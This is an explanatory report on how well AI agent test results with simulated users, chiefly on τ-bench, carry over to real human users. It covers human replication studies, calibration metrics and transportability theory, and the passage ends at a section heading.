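# When results against simulated users carry over to real people

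## What is a simulated user, and what does it mean for a result to carry over?

A simulated user is a script or a language model that plays the person's part in a conversation with an AI system. Developers test, and sometimes train, chatbots and AI agents with simulated users because recruiting people for every conversation is slow and expensive. The method comes from research on spoken-dialogue systems in the 2000s. It spread widely once language models could play a customer, a patient or a student from a paragraph of instructions.

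This kind of test scores the system with a simulated user, but the developer usually wants to know how the system will do with people. The result carries over if the developer can use that score, along with what they know about how simulated users differ from people, to reach the right conclusion about people. How much has to match between the simulated and real cases depends on what the developer wants to conclude.

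### One test from start to finish

τ-bench (short for Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark) tests AI customer-service agents in two invented businesses, a shop and an airline. The company Sierra, which builds such agents, released it in June 2024. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, illustrate it with an airline task. The simulated user is a general language model, GPT-4 in the original version, and its instruction casts it as a customer named Mia Li. She wants to change her most recent reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The instruction adds that she is concise.

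The system under test, the AI whose behaviour the test measures, never sees this instruction. It has a policy document with the airline's rules and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to look up a customer, cancel a reservation or book a flight. The tools give it its only access to a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The simulated user cannot access the database at all.

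The simulated customer first asks to change the flight. The system calls a tool to read the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 18:00 the day before. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows customers to cancel them within 24 hours of booking. The clock in the test reads 15:00, so 21 hours have passed. The system explains this and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The simulated customer accepts the cancellation, the system calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status in the database changes to "cancelled". The conversation continues until the user model outputs a stop marker.

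A program does the scoring, without a person or a language model. It compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and it searches the system's messages for any facts the customer asked for. In one retail task, for example, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to hear both amounts. To pass, the system must return the water bottle, make no other change to the database, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. The system scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

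This only works if each task has a single correct ending. If an instruction left out the payment method, the simulated customer might give a different answer on each run, and the final database would differ even if the system made no mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each instruction after trial runs until they found no ambiguity, and ran every retail task more than 40 times as a check.

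Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) include a failed conversation in the first version of their paper. A customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat. The system processes the keyboard exchange straight away, but the shop's policy allows only one exchange per delivered order, so the thermostat can no longer be exchanged and the task scores 0. A system can also break the policy and still pass, for example by issuing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, because the final database is still correct.

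A later version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added a telephone company whose simulated customers can check and switch settings on a mock phone, such as airplane mode, when the system asks them to. Tying the simulated user to the phone's state also made it more reliable. Barres and colleagues put its error rate at 16% in the telephone tasks, against 40% in the older retail tasks. The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026), adds a bank and live voice calls, and corrects many of the older tasks.

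### Producing the turns and rating the result

A simulated user can produce the user's turns, and it can rate the system afterwards, as a customer does in a satisfaction survey. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate jobs. In τ-bench, the simulated user only produces turns, and the database check does the rating. Many open-ended conversations have no database to check, so a language model supplies the rating as well. It may be the model that played the user or a separate judge that reads the transcript.

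Either job can go wrong without the other. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and scored them in several ways. A language-model judge agreed with the database check in only 56.2% of cases. Both methods scored the same conversations, so the disagreement comes entirely from the rating, and more lifelike user turns would not have fixed it. The judge was consistent, repeating its own verdict 98.2% of the time. In 11 conversations the system made a database change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them.

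### Rule-based, role-played and fine-tuned simulated users

The first simulated users were rule-based. Researchers built them because they wanted spoken-dialogue systems to learn from data what to say next, and they didn't have enough recorded dialogues. Training required on the order of 10,000 dialogues, but recorded collections held about 1,000, and nobody could record people talking to a system that did not yet exist.

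*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) proposed a simulated user made of a goal and an agenda. The goal lists constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top, and at each turn the program takes one or more items off the top. If the system replies "Ok, a wine bar. What pricerange?", rules push two items onto the stack, a correction about the beer and an answer about the price. The program gives the correction first and saves the price for a later turn, so the agenda acts as a crude form of memory.

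The model has so few parameters that Schatzmann and colleagues could set them by hand. They trained a tourist-information system over 60,000 simulated dialogues and then tried it on 40 people, who found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 dialogues. Training with a hand-written simulated user therefore produced a system that worked for people, at least for finding a bar or a hotel in a fictitious town. They pointed out that this did not show that the system had learned the best policy for people.

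Rule-based simulated users are still in use. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes them as stable, reproducible and cheap to run, but poor in linguistic variety. The rules also take a lot of work to write and are hard to extend to a new subject, as *MUSE* (2026) also points out. Researchers soon tried to learn user behaviour from recorded dialogues instead. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* did this for the agenda model, and others later trained neural networks. According to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), learned simulated users depend on having enough data, and their behaviour is harder to inspect.

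To create a role-played simulated user, the tester tells a general language model to act as a user, as τ-bench does. This requires no rules or recorded dialogues. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, call this the most common approach. They use a typical prompt, which states the user's goal and includes the lines "You are role-playing as a human USER" and "avoid being too detailed in your responses". Refinements include opening with a message that a real person wrote and giving the model a persona ("Be Impatient"). *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing systems that recommend things in conversation, offers a version with a second prompt used only to decide whether the user would stop talking at that point.

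A language model that plays a user this way has usually been trained as a helpful assistant, and it tends to write like one. Fine-tuned simulated users are meant to avoid this. The developer trains a language model further on the turns that real people wrote, so that it learns to predict the person's next message instead of the assistant's. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built similar models and found that GPT-4o's performance in simulated coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when their model played the user. The choice of simulated user therefore matters a great deal, though the drop alone does not show which figure is closer to the result with real people.

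### Why testers use them, and where

The obvious reason to simulate users is to save money and time. Yao and colleagues reported spending about 38 cents per task on the system's side of the conversation and 23 cents on the user's. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected human participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four τ-bench tasks.

The difference adds up because testers want to repeat the same task many times. A company that deploys an agent cares whether it succeeds every time as well as how often it succeeds on average. In τ-bench, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer test of business workflows, where Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.5% on one attempt to 47.5% on all twenty. Running each of the 507 workflows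 twenty times requires over 10,000 conversations. At the pace of Seshadri's participants, that would take people about 1,500 hours for every system tested.

User safety is another reason for simulation, according to Suh and colleagues, since a half-trained model might harm real people but can interact with simulated users instead.

The best-studied tests with simulated users are in customer service, but Zhou and colleagues also cite software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction, and Seshadri and colleagues mention mathematics tutoring and daily planning. Safety testers have simulated users play people in distress or people who ask for dangerous help. *HumanLM* (2026) adds that simulated users can help train systems as well as test them, by generating training data and by supplying the reward signal when a model learns to hold longer conversations.

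Checks against real people lagged well behind this work. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of simulated and human users in interactive settings as scarce. Studies since then have found real differences. When Zhou and colleagues had people play the user on τ-bench, the system succeeded less often than it did when most general-purpose language models played the user.

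### What a tester may want to carry over

Let $V_S(a)$ be the expected score of system $a$ with simulated users, and $V_H(a)$ its expected score with human users. Both are averages over tasks and over chance variation between conversations. On a pass-or-fail test such as τ-bench, $V_S(a)$ is the probability that system $a$ passes a randomly chosen task when a simulated user plays the customer.

The subscript $S$ stands for one particular simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the system on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that role and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running more conversations gives a tighter estimate of $V_S(a)$ but does not bring that estimate closer to $V_H(a)$.

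A tester who has measured $V_S$ may want to conclude any of several things about people. The most demanding is a level claim, that $V_H(a)$ equals $V_S(a)$, or comes within some stated margin of it. A company needs this if it plans to hand 80% of its calls to the system and staff a help desk for the rest. A difference claim says that one system beats another by the same amount with people as in simulation:

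$$V_H(a) - V_H(b) = V_S(a) - V_S(b).$$

That is enough to decide whether an upgrade is worth its price. A ranking claim is only that the system that does better in simulation also does better with people, which is all a developer needs to know to choose between two candidates. The weakest claim is that a failure seen in simulation can also occur with people.

The invented scores below compare systems A and B. The first row shows the result from the simulation, and each other row shows a possible result from a study with people.

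| Users | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B | Strongest claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 80% | 70% | +10 | |
| People, outcome 1 | 65% | 55% | +10 | Difference |
| People, outcome 2 | 60% | 57% | +3 | Ranking |
| People, outcome 3 | 55% | 62% | −7 | "This failure can occur" |

In outcome 1, the simulation overrates both systems by 15 points. Both level claims are wrong, but the difference between A and B is correct because the errors cancel. In outcome 2, it overrates A by 20 points and B by 13, so A still leads with real people, but by less. In outcome 3, it overrates A by 25 points and B by only 8. B is better with real people, so a developer who trusted the simulation would release the worse system. Even then, the tester may have seen A make the mistake from the Yusuf Rossi example, exchanging one item before hearing about the other, and real shoppers may run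 into it too.

If the level claims for two systems hold exactly, so does the difference claim, and an exact difference claim implies the ranking. If each simulated score is only within 5 points of the human one, the simulated difference between the two systems can be off by as much as 10 points, so only a simulated lead of more than 10 points guarantees the order.

The claim about failures is somewhat separate from this chain because it concerns particular conversations, not averages. A system responds to the text it receives, so if a real person typed the same words as the simulated user, with the same database behind the tools, the system would be just as likely to fail. The remaining question is whether any real customer would write something like those words. It is easy to believe that a customer would mention a keyboard first and a thermostat second, but much harder to believe that one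 would send the thirty turns of strange and perfectly patient messages that some other failure might require. The claim also doesn't work in reverse, since a system that never fails with a simulated user may still fail with a real person who writes something the simulated user never would.

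## What happened when people took the simulated user's place?

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to replace it with a person and keep the task, the system and the scoring the same. Two groups of researchers have done this with τ-bench, and others have done it with medical advice and online shopping.

### All of τ-bench with people as the customers

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each of three batches of participants covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations. A participant read the task instruction, played the customer in a chat window, ended the conversation with a stop command and filled in a survey. GPT-5.2 was the system under test throughout, and it also handled the same tasks with 31 simulated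 users. Of these, 27 were general language models and four were models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or characters.

The comparison of customers' messages covers four dimensions: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, clarification (questions, hedging and expressions of certainty), and reactions to errors. Programs did the counting by matching words and patterns. In the table, UserLM-8b is a fine-tuned simulated user, and CoSER-8B comes from research on literary role-play.

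| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and other identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two turns (50 tasks) | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
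| Turns that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8b) |
| Turns that switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing this customer answered the request for a name and ZIP code with "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave a user ID when that failed, and replied "I am not sure" when the system asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added, without being asked, that it had forgotten the order number. Its conversation took three turns.

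The figures on error reactions are the weakest of the four sets. The programs searched every turn for signs of frustration or a change of approach, whether or not the system had just made a mistake, so a customer who asks for the red one "instead" can count as changing approach. Zhou and colleagues give examples of people getting blunt with a system that had found the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised to it, but they picked these examples to illustrate the pattern.

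When people played the user, the system passed τ-bench's database check in 63.6% of conversations. It passed more often when most of the general models played the user, with a highest rate of 77.8%. Sampling error can't account for a difference that large, since the human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a margin of about four points either way. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who supply everything at once and never lose patience. That seems plausible from the transcripts, though the researchers did not change one behaviour at a time to see which ones affect the success rate.

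The system did worse with the four specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues put this down to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent, which makes a task hard to complete without making the test more realistic.

Zhou and colleagues also had a language-model judge score each conversation on how well the person had played the part, and kept only those that scored at least 80 out of 100. They tried the judge on 51 conversations that one of them had labelled by hand. It rejected 15 of these, including six that the human had accepted. The check removes people who didn't try, but it probably also removes some of the confused and careless customers that a real shop has to serve. The success rate with unfiltered people could well be lower than 63.6%.

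### How much of the gap exceeds ordinary variation among people?

Two groups of people won't behave identically either, so Zhou and colleagues also compared the human batches with one another. For the behaviours they counted, they used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If $M$ is the simulated user's rate and $H$ the human rate, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, so its politeness score is $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \times 100 = 47.6$. Its score for short turns is only 6.7. The score depends on the ratio of the two rates, not on which is higher, so a model with twice the human rate and a model with half of it both score 66.7. It also compares only averages, so a simulated user that matched the human average in every conversation would score 100, even though real customers vary more than that.

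For success rates they use the calibration gap, or ECE. The letters stand for expected calibration error, a measure that machine-learning researchers devised to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The tester sorts the tasks into bins by difficulty, takes the difference between the simulated and human success rates in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_S(b) - \hat p_H(b)\bigr|.$$

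Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and $\hat p_S(b)$ and $\hat p_H(b)$ are the success rates with simulated and human users. Because the formula ignores the sign of each bin's difference, an overestimate on easy tasks cannot cancel an underestimate on hard ones. The calibration gap can therefore be large even when the two overall success rates are the same, and it is never smaller than the difference between them.

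The User-Sim Index (USI) combines all of this into one number out of 100. It is the plain average of six scores: the four dimension scores (each an average of several Dice scores), a score for how closely the simulated user's ratings match people's, and $100 \times (1 - \text{ECE})$. People compared with other people score 92.9, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

The parts of the index are more informative than the total:

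| | People against other people | Highest score of any simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 78.3 |

Each of those highest scores belongs to a different model. In style and ratings, every simulated user differs from people much more than people differ from one another, but in clarification the best model differs only a little more.

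The answer for success rates is less clear, because the paper's two results tables give the same behaviour scores but different calibration gaps. In the main table, human batches differ from one another by 0.069, while the closest simulated user (MiniMax-M2.5) differs from people by 0.088 and the median simulated user by 0.174. In the appendix, the human figure is 0.081, GPT-4o's is 0.096 and the median is 0.123. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches the human figure in the appendix, but its gap in the main table is 0.216. The median gap exceeds the human one by about 10 percentage points in the main table and 4 in the appendix.

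In both tables, a few simulated users predicted the success rate with people about as well as results from one batch of people predicted the rate with another batch, and most did worse. Qwen3-Next-80B got the success rates roughly right, ranking near the top of both tables (0.099 and 0.087), even though it didn't sound much like a customer and scored only 38.5 for communication style.

The human-to-human figure is also hard to interpret, because chance alone could produce it. Each batch had one conversation per task. If the 165 tasks were split into five equal bins, and two batches had the same underlying success rate of 64% in every bin, their observed rates in each bin would still differ by up to about 9 points on average. Two identical groups could therefore produce a figure of 0.07 or 0.08, and three conversations per task are too few to measure how much people really vary.

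### Ratings, and what people counted as success

Zhou and colleagues also had people and language models rate the same conversations. They looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average model's. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the system seemed were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the system again were 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But its ratings of whether the system had completed the task were 0.15 points lower than people's.

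The database check did not match people's opinions either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. They judged 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they considered at most 67% fully successful. If both figures treat partial success the same way, people were no more likely to call a conversation successful when it had passed. They also rated efficiency and overall quality nearly the same for passes and failures.

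Some of this mismatch is expected. One survey answer was that the system had not done what the person wanted because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. Of the conversations where people chose that answer, 81% passed the database check. In those that passed, the system was right to refuse, but the customer still left without a refund. People also couldn't see the database, so they may have missed a refund sent to the wrong card. A shop would want to know both figures, but the 63.6% is a success rate by the database check and a poor guide to how many customers would have left satisfied.

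### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues covered fewer tasks with a wider range of people. Their participants used GPT-4o and lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They divided the Americans by age and by dialect (white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, or AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

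To choose the tasks, they ran τ-bench's retail set five times with GPT-4o as both system and customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successful runs, from zero to five, for a total of 18. They removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that people would write as they normally do.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
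| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups held up after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was larger among older people. Among those aged 55 and over, the system succeeded in 52.1% of conversations with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, though there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Since every AAVE speaker was Black and every Standard American English speaker was white, it's unclear whether the system struggled with the dialect itself or with something else that differed between the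 groups. In the transcripts, the system more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, when talking with AAVE speakers (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%), which hints at where it went wrong.

As in the larger study, the simulated customer used courtesies about twice as often as people did (in 39.2% of turns, against 19.9%). But people took a similar number of turns and used a similar number of words per turn, so human customers are not always as curt as those Zhou and colleagues saw.

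The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with the simulated customer and 45 with people, and judged who was to blame. They blamed the system for 48.9% of the failures with the simulated customer and the customer for 40.0%. When people played the customer, they blamed the system for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work mostly on the system's execution and might never see how often people misread a task or carry out only part of it.

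Seshadri and colleagues found a nine-point difference when they changed the model playing the customer. They caution that the newer model may have been trained on τ-bench's tasks, so the difference may not come entirely from how the models talk.

### Did simulation underrate the system on hard tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues' main claim about accuracy is that tests with simulated users underestimate the system's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. On the tasks where the system had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of participants.

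The overall averages don't help in judging this claim. The simulated average is 50% by construction, because there are three tasks at each of six levels from 0% to 100%. People's average of 45.2% looks close to that, and the 50.6% for Standard American English speakers looks almost perfect, but only because errors at different levels cancel. The published averages also imply that nearly all the errors at the other four levels overrate the system. The underestimate comes only from the tasks that the simulated customer failed every time.

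Some of that underestimate may come from the sorting. A task that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so some of the "0%" tasks probably had true success rates above zero. If the true success rates of retail tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the tasks that fail all five runs have an average true rate of $1/7$, or about 14%. Success rates on the hardest tasks would then appear 14 points higher with people, even if they behaved exactly like the simulated customer. The actual difference was 31 points, so there may be a real underestimate as well. At the 60% level, sorting would explain only about 3 of the 21 points.

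On the same assumption, and allowing for chance because each level had only three tasks, sorting alone would produce a calibration gap of roughly 11 points. The gap for Standard American English speakers was 11.7, so it is weak evidence that the simulated customer misrepresents them. The gap for AAVE speakers was 20.3, well above the 11 points expected from sorting. The difference in success between the two groups does not depend on the sorting, because both drew on the same 18 tasks.

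In a partial test in the appendix, Seshadri and colleagues ran the simulated customer again with an instruction to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But if the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly, about 11 of 18 would move in a re-run with the same prompt. They don't report such a re-run, so the selection effect remains a possible explanation. Sorting the tasks on five runs and then measuring them on five new ones would have settled the question.

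### Telling the simulated user to act more like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a less polite and less forthcoming simulated user by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the 11% they measured for people on those tasks. It also revealed less at the start. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. It showed even less emotion than before, although the prompt had asked for frustration. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration gap grew from 0.18 to 0.29. They tested only one prompt on one model, and they don't conclude that prompting cannot work.

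In an appendix, Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results from asking the simulated customer to be less polite. This narrowed the calibration gap by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but widened it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city narrowed the gap by 7.9 points for India, widened it by 8.6 for Kenya and made almost no difference for Nigeria. The researchers re-sorted the tasks after every re-run, so shifts of this size could be mostly noise.

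### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

In τ-bench, the customer only has to get the system to do something. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache also has to understand the reply and decide what to do, and a simulated user may do either differently from a person.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written for the study, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then said what kind of care they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, which for most people was a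 search engine or a trusted website.

The three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing care and better at naming conditions.

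The transcripts show that information was lost both when people described the symptoms and when they chose a final answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's opening message left out necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answer. The chatbots typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Most of the suggestions were wrong, and people were not good at picking the right one.

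Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. GPT-4o names a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given these scenarios directly, so telling it to act as if it knew no medicine may not have made it much worse at recognising the right answer in a list.

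Real people were less likely to name a relevant condition with a chatbot than without one. The control group's odds were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's rate at 48% or less. A tester who compared the simulated patients' inflated score of 60.7% with that rate would have concluded the opposite, that chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them.

Simulated patients' scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For level of care, simulated patients scored exactly 0% or 100% over ten conversations in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, while people's results were much more mixed. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the two sets of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score 10 points higher on a scenario, people do too, and a slope of 0 would mean no relation. The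 slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios, the margins of error are wide (±0.25 to ±0.51), so a moderate relation is still possible. These results come from 2024 models, and newer chatbots may be better at drawing out symptoms.

### Shoppers and their digital twins

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tried to simulate particular people. Forty participants each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor for up to $400. They also answered long questionnaires about their habits and personality. The researchers turned each person's answers into a description and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play that person, as a "digital twin", on the same tasks.

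The twins matched people's decisions to buy or not with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. But all the participants found something to buy, so a twin that bought a product every time would have scored 1. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a harder test, with 31,865 recorded sessions of real customers shopping online. Even a model fine-tuned on people's clicks reached an F1 score of only 0.34 on the final purchase and predicted 17.26% of individual actions correctly.

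In Sun and colleagues' study, the twin chose the same product as its human counterpart in only one session in 80 (1.3%). This figure is hard to interpret because nobody asked the participants to repeat the task, and a person who shops for a monitor twice may well pick two different ones. The comparison of variety is easier to interpret. Duplicates made up 45% of the twins' choices but 23% of people's, so a shop that relied on the twins would expect demand to be concentrated on too few products.

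The twins wrote about as many messages as people but looked at more of the recommended items. They were also less satisfied with what they picked, at 3.97 out of 5 against 4.5 for people. Yet they hardly ever complained about Rufus, while some people were annoyed that it got their gender wrong or showed them too few options.

### Which way the error runs

In both τ-bench studies the simulated users were too polite, and in the medical and shopping studies their results were less varied than people's. The scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With general language models as users, the system usually scored higher than it did with people, by up to 14 points in Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench study and by more than 26 points when simulated patients named conditions. With the specialised models in Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored lower. Ratings also erred in both directions.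 GPT-5.1's ratings of the experience of talking to the system were too high, while the shopping twins' ratings of their own purchases were too low.

A plausible reason is that a simulated user can make a system's job easier, by volunteering every detail and forgiving mistakes, but also harder, by losing track of its own instructions. Which effect is larger will depend on the model and the task. A simulated score may therefore match the human one because two large errors cancel, and they may not cancel for the next system.

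This means we can't correct simulated scores by taking about ten points off each one. The right correction for GPT-4o as an airline customer would be wrong for UserLM-8b in the same role, and much too small for GPT-4o as a patient. The τ-bench studies also can't show whether a simulated user would at least rank two systems correctly, because the people in each study, who were in any case paid to play customers, dealt with only one system.

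## What does transportability theory require?

To correct a simulated score, a tester needs to know something about how simulated users differ from real people. Transportability theory, a branch of causal inference, covers how much knowledge is enough and how to use it. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) say that earlier writing on the subject mostly lists "threats", the things that can go wrong when researchers apply a result in a new setting. They looked instead for "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which applying the result is justified.

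Transportability theory deals with a source, where researchers have run an experiment, and a target, where they want to know what the same experiment would show. Most examples in the original work are medical, with two cities as source and target. In this report, the source is a test with simulated users and the target is the same test with real people.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly influence the second. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct influence. Each variable has a mechanism, which is a function that produces its value from chance and the variables with arrows into it. The graph shows what goes into each function but not what the function is.

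The do-operator distinguishes what happens when people choose something from what happens when somebody assigns it to them. Suppose a company offers customers a choice of two systems, and those with difficult problems mostly pick the older one. The company's records give $P(y \mid a)$, the probability of outcome $y$ among customers who chose system $a$. This probability depends on both the quality of the system and the difficulty of those customers' problems. The expression $P(y \mid do(a))$ is the probability of $y$ if the company gave everybody system $a$. On the graph, $do(a)$ removes all arrows into the system variable, fixes its value at $a$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

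The notation $do(a)$ means that the experimenter sets $a$, as in a randomised experiment. This also happens in a test with simulated users, because the tester decides which system handles each conversation. An asterisk marks the target population, which here is real users. On a pass-or-fail test, the probability of a pass is therefore the simulated score $V_S(a)$ under $P(y \mid do(a))$ and the human score $V_H(a)$ under $P^*(y \mid do(a))$.

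### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim begin with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in every age group. Doctors in New York want to know the effect there, but New Yorkers are older on average and nobody can repeat the trial. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the doctors can average the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each result by that group's share of New York's population.

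A selection diagram is a causal graph that both settings share, with an extra "selection node" pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. In this example, a selection node points to age, but none points to the outcome because we assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If every variable had a selection node, the two cities would have no known mechanism in common, and the Los Angeles trial would be of no use in New York.

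A set of variables $Z$ licenses transport if, for anyone whose $Z$ and treatment are known, learning which setting they came from gives no further information about the outcome. In symbols, with $S$ for the selection nodes and $A$ for the treatment or system,

$$Y \perp S \mid Z, A$$

must hold in the diagram after removing the arrows into $A$. The term for this property is S-admissibility. To check it, one traces every path from a selection node to the outcome and asks whether $Z$ blocks it. A variable in $Z$ normally blocks any path that runs through it. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. Holding that variable fixed opens the path instead.

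If both settings record such a $Z$, and the system can't influence it, then

$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\, P^*(z).$$

The left side is the probability of outcome $y$ if people used system $a$, which is what the tester wants to know. The term $P(y \mid do(a), z)$ is the probability of that outcome among users of type $z$ in the source, and it comes from the simulated test. The term $P^*(z)$ is the share of people who are of type $z$. Only this term requires human data, which the tester can collect before anyone uses the system.

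Demographers have reweighted results like this for about a century. The theory adds an explanation of when reweighting is justified. Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) tried the method on invented data, where they knew the right answer, in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*. In their data, an AI assistant improved code review by an average of 16.7 units among 1,000 imaginary programmers, but helped experienced ones less. A mock experiment recruited about 175 of these programmers, mostly less experienced ones. Comparing recruits with and without the assistant greatly overstated the average benefit for the whole population. Reweighting by experience brought the estimates close to the true value, although they varied a lot across 50 runs. Fitting a regression on experience and averaging its predictions over the whole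 population gave steadier estimates.

### What completeness means

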